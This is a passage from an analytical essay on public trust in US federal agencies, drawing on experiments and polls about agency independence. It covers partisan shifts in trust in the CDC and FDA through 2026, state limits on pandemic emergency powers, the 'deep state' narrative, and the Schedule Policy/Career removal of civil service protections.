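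Compared with the active control condition, presidential control lowered the CFPB's legitimacy rating by 0.27 points, left the DOT's almost unchanged, and raised the EPA's by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. If the public shared Chief Justice Roberts's view that agencies answer to the people through the president, presidential control should have raised all three ratings.

Party explains some of this. Trump voters rated the DOT and EPA decisions 0.55 and 0.63 points higher when they read that Trump had influenced them, and rated the DOT decision 0.42 points lower when Biden had. Biden voters rated the CFPB decision 0.38 points lower when Trump had influenced it, but Biden's involvement made no detectable difference to their ratings. These figures are less reliable than the overall averages because they come from twelve small groups, and most of the other comparisons showed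 nothing clear. But where party made a clear difference, it moved ratings roughly two to three times as much as protecting the experts did. The estimated effect of protecting experts was positive for every combination of voter and president, though not always large enough to rule out chance.

In *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*, Feinstein (2024) tested Roberts's argument more directly. He asked 5,387 people to rate how "accountable … to people like you" a bank regulator was, again from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.43 when they read that the president appointed its officials, could fire them at will and reviewed their proposals, compared with 3.82 when they read neutral facts, such as the regulator's address. None of the three presidential powers made a detectable difference on its own.

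Other participants in this second study read that the regulator's officials had for-cause protection, which *Slaughter* took from FTC commissioners. Feinstein found that insulation did not make the agency seem more accountable, though it compared favorably with presidential control. The neutral account scored below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned toward seeing the regulator as unaccountable even when they had read nothing about the president.

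The two sets of experiments used different agencies and protections, so their results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that people can accept an insulated agency's decisions as legitimate without believing that the agency is accountable to them.

### A general crisis or local ones

A revolt against expert agencies may not require broad public distrust of them. *Capturing the Public* (White and Neblo, 2021) calls the evidence for a general crisis of trust "surprisingly weak". It cites polls in which 65 percent of Americans approved of the Internal Revenue Service, which collects their taxes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had the lowest rating of any agency, at 46 percent, still higher than the 39 percent for the presidency and 13 percent for Congress.

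White and Neblo argue that particular agencies suffer local crises instead. An agency is in crisis, on their definition, to the degree that its policies meet widespread or intense resistance, and the crisis is serious when resistance threatens to make a policy fail. They list five conditions that produce one:

- The two sides disagree about a principle and are not merely competing for benefits.
- There is little stable middle ground.
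- Each side tries to win by influencing the agency's policy.
- Both sides have the means to create a crisis.
- Each side sees the other as an enemy with no right to compete.

The main examples are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the pandemic and ICE during Trump's first term. Neither agency's head had for-cause protection, so a legitimacy crisis can occur even when an agency is under presidential control. The examples also show that hostility can come from the left as well as the right.

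White and Neblo nevertheless think agencies help cause the hostility they face. Once a new agency can distribute costs and benefits, the people affected can either argue in good faith about what it should do or try to take control of it. Each side knows the other might stop arguing and reach for power, so each builds up its own power as a precaution, which leads the other to build up more. Trust falls, good-faith argument becomes harder, and opponents start to look like enemies.

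In White and Neblo's account, the effect of insulation depends on whether a party can capture the agency. If a legislature could put an agency out of every party's reach, the parties would have less to gain from fighting over it. But if one party could seize the agency and use the same protections to keep its appointees in place, the fight would matter more. White and Neblo support this mechanism with theory and examples but do not test it statistically, so it is best read as an explanation of how a local crisis might grow.

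### What Americans say about independent agencies

Polls measure more directly whether people want agencies that the president cannot control. In March 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,249 adults a briefing and arguments on both sides, then asked whether seven agencies should stay independent of the president. The program's *Public Opposes Expanding Presidential Power to Control Independent Agencies* (2025) reports that 65 to 69 percent would keep each one independent. Majorities of Republicans, 52 to 57 percent, agreed for six of the seven. Republicans split almost evenly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with 50 percent for independence and 49 percent for presidential control.

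In the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey of Americans on Independent Agencies and Executive Power* (2025), 69 percent of respondents found it convincing that independent agencies too often become unaccountable and that presidential control would help, including 82 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats. But 81 percent found an argument for independence convincing. That argument asked them to imagine their least favorite president in charge of the stock market, workers' rights and elections. Many people evidently believe both that these agencies escape the public's control and that handing them to a president would be worse. Their reasoning resembles the insurance motive that Gratton and Edenhofer describe.

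Younger adults were less supportive of agency independence. Among those aged 18 to 34, 48 percent would give the president control of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces workers' right to organize, compared with 22 percent of those 65 or older. A single survey cannot show whether younger adults will change their minds as they age.

The briefing may have increased support for independence. Only 30 percent of respondents said they were very aware that some agencies are independent, and 34 percent knew little or nothing about it. YouGov (2026) questioned 7,027 adults the day after *Slaughter*, without such a briefing. If its published figures follow the usual order, from strong approval to "not sure", 37 percent approved of the ruling, 46 percent disapproved and 18 percent had no opinion. Independence still led, but by much less than in the Maryland survey.

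Earlier polling suggests that opposition to presidential control is not only opposition to Trump. Andrew Reeves, a political scientist, studied decades of polls and found that public support for presidents acting alone was consistently low. Voice of the People's *Americans Want To Rein In Presidential Power* quotes his conclusion that these views "shifted only slightly" when the president changed. His finding is only indirect evidence about the firing of commissioners, however, because he studied presidents acting alone in general.

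The Federal Reserve is a useful test because the Court let its governors keep their protection. In the Maryland survey, 67 percent wanted to keep its regulation of banks independent, about the same share as for the FTC. The question covered bank supervision and emergency lending but left out interest rates, where a president has the most obvious motive to interfere. Feinstein also cites an experiment by Carola Binder and Christina Skinner, which found that the president's supporters were more willing to expand the Federal Reserve's role. Binder and Skinner suggest that these supporters might also favor a central bank less independent of him. So even for a central bank, support for independence may weaken among voters whose side is in power.

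### How insulation can raise trust and still provoke an attack

An agency's average rating can rise while a minority turns against it. If protecting the experts raised the ratings of 90 people in every 100 by 0.3 points and lowered those of the other ten by 0.7, the average would still rise by 0.2, about what Feinstein found. The ten might be borrowers who can no longer get a payday loan, or truckers who have lost overtime. Feinstein compared Trump voters with Biden voters and found no group that reacted badly to protected experts, but he did not report separate results for people whom the decisions would hurt.

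Those people are also the most likely to need a remedy. Political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, whose work Feinstein discusses, used a national survey and focus groups to study how Americans want government to work. They found people "surprisingly smitten with the notion of elite experts making choices" and mostly unwilling to take part in policy themselves. But people wanted to be able to step in on rare occasions, such as when they suspected officials of acting in their own interest. Most citizens may therefore be happy with an insulated agency for years and discover only after a decision has hurt them that they cannot dismiss the people who made it.

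At that point, weakening the agency may be their only practical way to reverse the decision. If a cabinet department had made the decision, they could vote for a president who promised a new secretary and a new rule. An agency with long terms and its own income may outlast several presidents, so a candidate who wants to satisfy them has more reason to promise to fire the agency's leaders or close it. Zürn's explanation is strongest here, and Feinstein's averages do not contradict it.

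Respondents to the Maryland survey chose between presidential control and an agency that was independent but "still accountable to Congress". Those who chose independence were therefore still choosing oversight by elected politicians. Their answers do not show that two-thirds of Americans would support an agency that neither Congress nor the president could overrule.

The survey also suggests that a leader can attack an independent agency without popular demand and still have most of his supporters accept the justification. Republicans were evenly divided over the FTC in the month Trump fired its Democratic commissioners, so he was not acting on a clear wish of his voters. But four in five Republicans already found it convincing that independent agencies become unaccountable.

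Feinstein raises the possibility that agencies lose their protection before they lose public trust. In this sequence, politicians call civil servants illegitimate and weaken their protection. People then trust the agency less because its experts look political, and their distrust makes it easier to weaken the protection again. On this account, insulation supports trust. Feinstein does not test this explanation, and it would be hard to tell apart from a true popular revolt by the end result alone, since both would leave an unpopular agency with few protections.

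### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Feinstein's participants lost nothing from the decisions they read about, and no politician urged them to object. A more decisive experiment would give participants something to lose, such as part of their payment for taking part, and have an agency decide whether they lose it. The experimenter would vary five things at random:

- whether the decision costs the participant money;
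- whether the officials are safe from dismissal;
- whether elected politicians can overturn the decision by an ordinary vote;
- whether the agency had good evidence for acting;
- whether a leader of the participant's own party attacks the agency.

Participants would rate the agency's legitimacy and then choose whether to leave it alone, reverse the decision, fire the officials or close the agency. The choice matters more than the rating, because the hypothesis concerns attacks and not low opinions. The explanations predict different results:

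| Explanation | Who should want to fire the officials or close the agency |
| --- | --- |
| Voters resent what they cannot reverse (Zürn) | People who lost money, especially if the officials are safe from dismissal and nobody can overturn the decision |
| Voters punish experts who exceed their mandate (Gratton and Lee) | People who learn that the agency acted without good evidence, whether or not its officials are safe |
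| Leaders start the revolt | People whose own party leader attacks the agency, including those who lost nothing |

An experiment to test whether job protection angers losers more than winners would need roughly 2,800 people. For his study of accountability, Feinstein calculated that he needed about 353 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. This experiment would have to compare two such differences, which by the same standard takes about 706 people in each of four groups. Testing whether a way to overturn the decision calms the losers would take several times more.

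Even then, losing a dollar in an online study is a weak substitute for losing a business. Researchers could also study a real case by interviewing the same people over several years. If protection breeds resentment, people hurt by a rise in interest rates should turn against the Federal Reserve, whose governors are still protected, more sharply than people hurt by an FTC decision turn against the FTC. They should also do so before their party's leaders tell them to.

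## How trust in health agencies split by party

Feinstein's participants judged agencies that no politician had attacked. During the COVID-19 pandemic, politicians attacked several agencies, and pollsters recorded what each party's supporters thought of them before and afterwards. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks disease and advises the public on avoiding it, was the most exposed to attack. It lost support, as did the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and vaccines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research.

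None of the three agencies is strongly insulated, because all belong to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary the president can dismiss. Governors and local officials, not the CDC, issued most of the orders that closed schools and businesses. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence on whether insulation causes resentment, but much better evidence on how distrust becomes partisan and what happens to it when one party takes control of an agency.

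### How the emergency divided the public

Emergencies draw attention to agencies that people normally ignore, and that attention alone can lower an agency's ratings without doing lasting damage. Gallup's *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021) shows that about six in ten Americans usually rated the CDC's work as excellent or good. That share fell to 50 percent during the 2014 Ebola outbreak but had recovered to 66 percent by 2017.

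In 2020, 85 percent of adults and 90 percent of Republicans trusted the CDC for information on the coronavirus, according to KFF (2026), a health policy research organization. But the measures that followed burdened some people far more than others. A hairdresser whose salon had to close lost her income, while a software engineer could work from home. School closures were much harder on a single mother with a job than on a retired couple.

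Party leaders then told their supporters how to interpret the advice. When President Trump announced the CDC's recommendation to wear masks in April 2020, he added that he did not expect to wear one himself. In *Government Agency Ratings Remain Largely Negative* (2023), Gallup linked Republicans' low opinion of the CDC to criticism from Trump and other Republican figures, but it did not test this interpretation.

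Critics could point to the CDC's reversals on masks. Until April 2020 it told healthy people they did not need them. In May 2021 it said vaccinated people could stop wearing masks indoors, and in July it asked them to resume wherever the virus was spreading quickly. An expert body should change its advice when the evidence changes, but people who already suspected the experts could take each change as proof that the experts had never known what they were doing.

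Gallup found that the share of Republicans who rated the CDC's work as excellent or good fell from 71 percent in 2019 to 14 percent in September 2021, while the share of Democrats who did so rose from 61 to 72 percent. Some of the Republican drop was a reaction to the change of president, since Republicans' ratings fell by an average of 25 points across the 13 agencies that Gallup measured in both years. But their rating of the CDC fell by 57 points, more than twice that average. Independents' rating of the CDC fell by 28 points, compared with an average of 14 across the agencies. Many independents lean toward one party, but such a large drop among people with weaker party ties suggests that the CDC's conduct, or the burden of following its advice, also mattered.

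### Party ratings from 2019 to 2026

Gallup has used the same question throughout, asking whether an agency is doing an "excellent, good, only fair or poor job". It counts "excellent" and "good" as positive. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports the results up to September 2026.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 64% | 70% | 61%* |
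| 2021 | 40% | 16% | 72%* |
| 2024 | 40% | 19% | 65% |
| 2025 | 31% | 29% | 34% |
| 2026 | 26% | 32% | 20% |

*Party members only. The other party figures include independents who lean toward the party.

In 2024 Democrats rated the CDC 46 points higher than Republicans did, but by 2026 Republicans rated it 12 points higher. Only about 600 people answered the CDC question in 2026, so the small rise in Republicans' ratings since 2025 could be due to chance, but the fall in Democrats' ratings is far too large to be.

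KFF asks people how much they trust the CDC to provide reliable information, and combines the answers "a great deal" and "a fair amount". The question was first about the coronavirus, then vaccines, and then health in general. TechTarget's *47% of patients trust CDC, down from start of RFK Jr. tenure* (2026) gives the 2023 figures, and KFF gives the January and July 2026 figures.

| Date | Subject of the information | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
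| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Coronavirus | 85% | 90% | – |
| September 2023 | Vaccines | 63% | 40% | 88% |
| January 2026 | Vaccines | 47% | 43% | 55% |
| July 2026 | Health | 51% | 49% | 58% |

KFF's figures are higher than Gallup's partly because people more readily say they have a "fair amount" of trust in an agency than rate it "good". A Democrat may also think that the CDC is doing a poor job under its present leaders and still believe most of the health information it publishes. That would explain why 58 percent of Democrats trusted its information in July but only 20 percent rated its work well in September.

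### What happened when one party took over the agencies

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. In June he removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on immunization and appointed replacements generally more skeptical of vaccines. In August the administration fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, and the agency's chief medical officer resigned. In October 2025 and January 2026, the CDC reduced its routine childhood vaccine recommendations from 17 diseases to 11.

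This resembles political capture, since Kennedy, the new secretary, replaced everyone on the vaccine committee and its advice moved toward his views. But in August 2026 he said that his department was "restoring faith in the public health agencies so people will take our advice".

Replacing the old experts brought back few Republicans, which suggests that distrust of those experts was not the main problem. In Gallup's series, the Republican rating fell by 51 points between 2019 and 2024 and regained 13 by 2026. The Democratic rating fell by 45 points between 2024 and 2026. *One Year In* (2026), a poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, surveyed 2,205 adults in March and April 2026 about whether they trusted the CDC's health recommendations. It found a larger drop among Democrats than Gallup did and a smaller gain among Republicans. HealthDay's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump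 Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026) reports that trust had fallen in a year from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats and from 77 to 47 percent among independents, and had risen from 63 to 67 percent among Republicans.

Trust in the FDA moved the same way, though Republicans gained more. According to WYDaily (2025), the share of Democrats who trusted the FDA's vaccine information fell from 86 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in April 2025, while the Republican share rose from 42 to 52 percent. By July 2026, when KFF asked about health information in general, the parties had nearly converged, with 52 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans trusting the FDA.

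The timing also counts against the idea that a purge restores trust. In April 2025, before Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee, KFF found that Republican trust in the CDC's vaccine information had risen by about ten points since 2023. By September, after he had replaced the committee, Republican trust was back to about four in ten, and it stayed there in January. The margins of error are about six points for each party, so some of this rise and fall may be noise, but there is no sign that the new committee raised Republican trust.

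KFF also asked how the shorter vaccine schedule affected trust in the health agencies. Among people who had heard of it, 53 percent said they trusted the agencies less and 14 percent said more. Even supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement split almost evenly, with 28 percent trusting the agencies more and 27 percent less. Only a third of Republicans were confident that federal health agencies act without interference from outside interests, a year after their party took charge of them.

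The share of Democrats who rated the CDC well fell from 61 percent in 2019 to 20 percent in 2026. *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) notes that Gallup's ratings swing whenever the White House changes hands, but Trump was president in both years. Much of the difference must therefore come from what his second administration did to the agency or what Democratic leaders said about it. Controlling an agency also does not guarantee that a party's supporters will approve of it. In 2025, 73 percent of Republicans rated the Department of Homeland Security positively, but only 29 percent said the same of the CDC.

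The distrust is also fairly specific to the agencies. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) compared surveys from September 2024 and August 2026. The share of people confident that the CDC provides trustworthy health information fell from 72 to 61 percent, and the share who were very confident fell from 29 to 13 percent. Confidence in the FDA fell from 73 to 59 percent and in the NIH from 74 to 61 percent. People's confidence in their own doctors barely changed, from 88 to 87 percent. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, had responded to an earlier Annenberg finding by citing a study of falling trust in doctors and hospitals. That study mainly covered the pandemic years, and Annenberg's figures for doctors have been nearly flat since 2023.

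People also distinguish between an agency's staff and its leaders. CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA* reports that in another Annenberg survey, conducted in February 2026, 67 percent of respondents had confidence in the agencies' career scientists and 43 percent in their leaders. This fits Feinstein's finding that people think slightly better of decisions made by protected experts. It also suggests that capturing an agency does not immediately destroy its staff's reputation.

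The takeover of the health agencies moved distrust from one party to the other and increased the total. The new Republican support may also be fragile. Brian Castrucci, who heads the foundation that cosponsored the Harvard poll, wondered in PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* whether it would survive another Democratic president. If that president replaced the vaccine committee again, Republicans would have the same complaint Democrats have now. This would be close to the cycle Gratton and Edenhofer describe.

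### States take back emergency powers

State legislatures responded to the pandemic by changing who could issue emergency orders. Between January 2021 and May 2022, 21 states adopted laws limiting the authority of governors and health officials in public health emergencies, according to Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research (2022). LawAtlas' *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* describes three main kinds: laws that made emergency orders expire sooner, laws that let the legislature end an order, and laws that restricted what an order could contain. Some barred governors or state health officials from requiring masks or vaccination, or from closing businesses (Moran-McCabe, 2021).

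By September 2021, more than half of the states had reduced public health powers in some way, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021). Most used ordinary statutes, but in three states the change came through an executive order, a ballot initiative or a state supreme court ruling. Legislators in at least 16 states had limited health officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. At least 17 states had banned COVID vaccine mandates or vaccine passports, or made vaccine requirements easier to avoid. These categories overlap, so the figures cannot be added.

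Kansas and Utah show how far the changes could go. Kansas let counties replace the governor's orders with weaker ones of their own (Medical Xpress, 2021). Utah limited the power of state and local health officials to issue emergency orders, limited the length and scope of those orders, and specified who could end them. Partisan rivalry is a plausible motive in Kansas, where a Republican legislature faced a Democratic governor, but it explains Utah less well, because Republicans held both the legislature and the governorship.

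These laws partly fit Zürn's argument that people resent decisions they cannot reverse, because many gave elected legislators a way to reverse such decisions. But governors are elected too, and they lost power along with the health officials. The laws shifted power from executives to legislatures as much as from experts to voters. They also remain in force after the emergency, so health officials facing a different disease may have to work under rules that legislators wrote in anger about this one. The movement continued in the 2025 legislative sessions, when at least eight states considered bills on public health authority and several places removed or limited the powers of health departments, according to ASTHO, the association of state and territorial health officials.

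### Expert overreach or partisan leadership?

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, put much of the blame on experts and the institutions that deferred to them. In *In Covid's Wake* (2025), they point out that before 2020, pandemic planners doubted that long closures would work and warned of the harm they could cause. In their account, officials then adopted such measures without properly weighing the harm to schoolchildren and to workers who could not stay at home. They also find that Democratic-leaning states, which generally kept restrictions longer, did not have clearly lower death rates before vaccines arrived. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the virus reached states at different times, and their populations differ in age and density. If the comparison holds, though, people harmed by the restrictions had a real grievance that did not depend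 on party leaders.

Critics also accuse scientific leaders of suppressing dissent. In October 2020 three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the old and the sick while others returned to normal life. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, privately called for a "devastating" published rebuttal. Many epidemiologists thought the plan would lead to a great many deaths, and a scientist may properly say so. But Collins controlled much of the country's medical research money, so his demand looked to critics like an attempt to close the debate. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the three scientists, became director of the NIH in 2025.

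Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky instead blame partisan leadership, above all Trump's, in *Pandemic Politics* (2022). They surveyed 3,000 Americans in March 2020 and found that Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say they had changed their behavior to avoid infection. The closures had only just begun, and the CDC had not yet reversed its advice on masks. According to KFF's figures, Republicans had not lost trust in the CDC when the pandemic began. The partisan difference in behavior cannot have resulted from the main harms and errors of the pandemic response, because it appeared before them, though it may partly reflect Republicans living in places with fewer early cases.

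Misinformation probably widened the gap, but KFF's polling suggests that it works more by creating doubt than firm beliefs. Few adults are certain that the false health claims in KFF's surveys are true. For most claims, at least half answer only "probably true" or "probably false", which leaves many people open to guidance from someone they trust. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to lean toward believing false claims about vaccines.

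Comparisons with other countries help separate the two explanations. Canada imposed closures similar to those in American states. Eric Merkley and colleagues found in 2020 that members of Parliament from every major party took the virus seriously, and that Canadians' willingness to keep their distance hardly varied by party. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the danger. Nicolás Ajzenman, Tiago Cavalcanti and Daniel Da Mata found that people in places that had supported him then became less careful than people elsewhere. Both results suggest that a similar emergency need not divide the public by party unless a political leader causes the division.

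But restrictions can also produce anger without such a leader. Frederik Jørgensen and colleagues surveyed people in eight Western countries from September 2020 to July 2021. People grew more tired of the rules over time and as the rules became stricter. Those who grew more tired also became more discontented with politics and more sympathetic to protest. Canada's early consensus did not last either. In 2022 truckers blockaded central Ottawa over vaccine mandates, and prominent Conservatives supported them.

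The evidence suggests that distrust followed party lines because of party leaders, and that the harms and errors of pandemic policy gave them so much discontent to use. The 28-point fall in trust among American independents is evidence for the effect of policy, and the much larger fall among Republicans is evidence for the effect of party leaders. None of the polls compares people in the same party whose jobs were affected differently, such as hairdressers and software engineers, which would be the most direct way to learn how much of the anger came from people's own losses.

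Expert overreach is a much weaker explanation for why Democrats turned against the CDC after 2024. Most Democrats approved of the agency throughout the years that Macedo and Lee criticize, and lost confidence only after Republicans took control of it.

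## The "deep state" story and the removal of civil service protection

Republican attacks on the CDC mostly concerned its advice on masks, schools and vaccines. The "deep state" story is a broader charge that career officials form a hidden government, which survives every election and works against the leaders voters choose. People who believe it object to insulation itself, because job protection would let a hidden government survive. In 2026 the Trump administration took job protection away from about 8,000 career staff and called this dismantling the deep state.

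### From Turkey to Washington

The phrase "deep state" translates the Turkish *derin devlet*, a supposed network of soldiers, intelligence officers, judges and gangsters acting beyond the control of elected governments. Turks had reason to suspect one. The army forced out governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980, and in 1996 a car crash near the town of Susurluk revealed that a senior police official, a member of parliament and a fugitive wanted for murder were traveling together. About a decade later, prosecutors under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government charged hundreds of officers, journalists and academics with belonging to a secret organization called Ergenekon. In 2019 a court found no proof that the organization had existed, but by then the trials had removed many of the government's opponents from public life.

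Mike Lofgren, a former Republican congressional aide, popularized the term "deep state" in the United States with a 2014 essay. His deep state included banks, defense contractors and technology companies, and he thought it prospered under both parties. After the 2016 election the meaning narrowed. When newspapers published leaks about Trump's advisers and Russia, his supporters in the media blamed the deep state, and Trump adopted the phrase too. By August 2020 he was applying it to drug regulators, accusing "the deep state, or whoever, over at the FDA" of slowing vaccine trials.

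In early polls, many people said they believed in a deep state, and the parties hardly differed. In April 2017 ABC News and the Washington Post asked whether military, intelligence and government officials were secretly trying to manipulate policy or this was a conspiracy theory. Forty-eight percent said such a deep state existed, including 46 percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats. In March 2018 Monmouth University asked about unelected government and military officials who secretly manipulate or direct national policy. Twenty-seven percent said such a group definitely existed, and another 47 percent said it probably did. Thirty-one percent of Republicans said it definitely existed, compared with 19 percent of Democrats.

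Most of Monmouth's respondents were not familiar with the term "deep state", so many were agreeing with a description they had just heard. In December 2020 NPR and Ipsos asked a more partisan question, whether a deep state was working to undermine Trump, and 39 percent said yes. The 2017 and 2018 questions mentioned military officials but not epidemiologists or bank examiners. The Annenberg findings on career health scientists suggest that people who suspect spies may still trust scientists. A vague suspicion of officials seems to have existed in both parties before Trump named it and directed it at a specific target.

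### How the story supports presidential control

Stephen Skowronek, John Dearborn and Desmond King, in *Phantoms of a Beleaguered Republic* (2021), pair the deep state story with the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president. Chief Justice Roberts relied on a form of this theory in *Trump v. Slaughter*. If the theory is correct, an official who follows professional custom or a scientific finding against the president's wishes is using the president's power, and routine administration can look like a plot.

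Belief in a "deep state" and the claim of complete presidential control strengthen each other. When a president who claims such control orders officials to depart from established practice, some of them object, delay or talk to reporters. He cites this as proof of a conspiracy and demands more control, which leads to more objections. Skowronek, Dearborn and King call both ideas phantoms because the Constitution gives Congress and the president a shared interest in administration but does not clearly assign responsibility for it to either. They draw mainly on one presidency, so their account is better at explaining how such a spiral can work than at showing how often one occurs.

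A small case from September 2019 shows how the spiral can begin. Trump wrote that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the National Weather Service's Birmingham office told the public that it did not. The forecasters were doing their job, but their correction became a dispute about loyalty, and five days later the service's parent agency disowned their statement.

### What career officials do

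Some officials have resisted elected leaders. James Jeffrey, Trump's envoy for Syria, said in 2020 that his team had played "shell games" to hide from its leaders how many American troops were there. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, pleaded guilty to altering an email that the bureau used in seeking to renew surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. James Sherk, who helped design the 2020 order on firing career staff, published a long list of other cases in 2022. In one, he reported, career lawyers in the Justice Department refused to work on a case accusing Yale of discriminating against Asian American applicants.

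Sherk collected many of his cases from political appointees, who saw the disputes from one side, and a list of cases doesn't show how common resistance is. Some famous cases also have little to do with tenure. Jeffrey was a retired diplomat whom the administration had brought back as an envoy. Miles Taylor, who wrote anonymously in the New York Times in 2018 that he was part of a "resistance", was a political appointee. Trump could have dismissed either man if he had known what they were doing.

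In *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000), Marissa Golden studied four agencies under Ronald Reagan, whose appointees wanted sharp policy changes. She found that career staff mostly cooperated, even when they disagreed. Resistance was strongest among civil rights lawyers, who had firm professional views about what the law required.

The best evidence on the party affiliation of career staff comes from *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), in which Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. About half of career staff were Democrats, and the Republican share fell to roughly a quarter by the end of the period. Career staff did not leave in large numbers when the presidency changed parties, so every president inherits many employees who probably voted against him.

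The economists then compared the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the other. Cost overruns on the contracts they managed were about 8 percent larger under the other party's president, so an overrun of $100,000 would become $108,000. The study attributes this to lower morale, and sabotage would be an unlikely explanation for late deliveries and overspending on routine purchases. The finding still gives some support to the complaint that staff work less well for a president they oppose. But if an administration replaced them with its own supporters, the next president from the other party would have the same problem.

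### From campaign promise to federal rule

Trump first acted on the complaint in October 2020 with Executive Order 13957, which created a federal job category called Schedule F. Career staff whose work influenced policy would lose their protection against dismissal. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. A government watchdog found no agency had yet placed any jobs in the category, according to FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule*. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a rule meant to prevent the category's revival.

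Trump revived it anyway on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14171, and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the government's personnel policy, issued the detailed regulation on 6 February 2026. In *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), OPM argues that the old restrictions on firing "entrench bureaucratic policy-resistance". It estimated that the change would eventually affect about 50,000 jobs, or 2 percent of the federal workforce.

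| | Most career staff | Schedule Policy/Career staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Merit procedures | Merit procedures |
| Grounds for dismissal | Misconduct, poor performance or similar cause | At will, though OPM forbids political discrimination |
| Warning | Written notice and a chance to reply | None required |
| Appeal | Merit Systems Protection Board, which can reverse a dismissal | None to the board |
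| Complaint of retaliation for whistleblowing | Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency, investigates | The employee's own agency investigates |

The last row matters most for an employee who reports wrongdoing. According to the National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), a commentary critical of the rule, the agency's head or general counsel would decide such complaints. Either may owe their job to the president. OPM gives agencies a model procedure but does not require them to use it. However, it promises to check that they comply with its ban on political firing.

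OPM received 40,500 public comments on the proposal and classified about 94 percent as opposed and 5 percent as supportive. The comments don't measure public opinion, because people choose whether to comment, and federal employees and their unions had strong reasons to do so. But they also give no sign of a popular movement demanding the change.

On 3 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14410, which moved the first group of jobs. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counts more than 4,800 positions in 54 major agencies, held by about 8,000 people, roughly a sixth of OPM's estimate. About 97 percent are at or above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. The White House budget office listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture listed 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000.

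The list does not closely match the stated aim of controlling people who make policy. Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found that it includes many managers of purchasing, budgets and personnel, as well as epidemiologists and physicians at the CDC. The Miami Herald reported that it also includes chief information officers and senior staff who oversee artificial intelligence. The order also covers career staff at independent boards and commissions, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*. Staff at such a body could therefore lose their protection from removal even if a court let its commissioners keep theirs.

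Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior managers because moving them is the easiest to defend in court, and that it will add other groups later. Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, reported in July that the administration had published too little for outsiders to establish the scope of even the first list. Moving a job to the new schedule does not dismiss the person who holds it, so the number of people moved does not measure how many have been fired.

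### Accountability and its critics

OPM argues that if civil servants can ignore a president's priorities without losing their jobs, the voters who chose those priorities do not get them. Congress has given the executive branch hundreds of thousands of specific duties, and a president must rely on civil servants to carry out all but a few. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, accepts that most civil servants carry out the law faithfully, but says that some "resist or slow-walk" presidential policies because they expect no consequences.

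The administration also argues that agencies cannot dismiss poor performers. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the text of the June order, cites a survey in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove a seriously poor performer. This is a problem for the public as well as for presidents, since an incompetent manager in a benefits office makes the service worse for everyone. But poor performance affects the whole workforce, and the schedule covers at most 2 percent of it. Making it easier to dismiss employees for cause would address the problem more directly.

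OPM adds that strong job protection is newer than its defenders imply. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required examinations for some federal jobs but left most firing to managers' discretion. Congress first allowed appeals of dismissals in 1944, and only for veterans. In 1963 a federal appeals court let an agency remove a man from a policy-making job because his superiors doubted he would advance their policies.

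Critics reply that Congress knew this history and chose stronger protection in 1978, after officials under Richard Nixon tried to fill career jobs with loyalists. The Civil Service Reform Act exempts jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from this protection. *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the whistleblower organization Government Accountability Project and an association of federal employees, argues that this phrase means political appointees, of whom there were about 4,000. It says every administration read the phrase that way from 1978 until Trump's first term. OPM reads it as describing duties that career employees can also have.

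The meaning of that phrase could determine how many jobs the schedule can cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the administration's reading includes people who merely view or circulate proposed regulations. On that reading, an assistant who forwards a draft rule could qualify.

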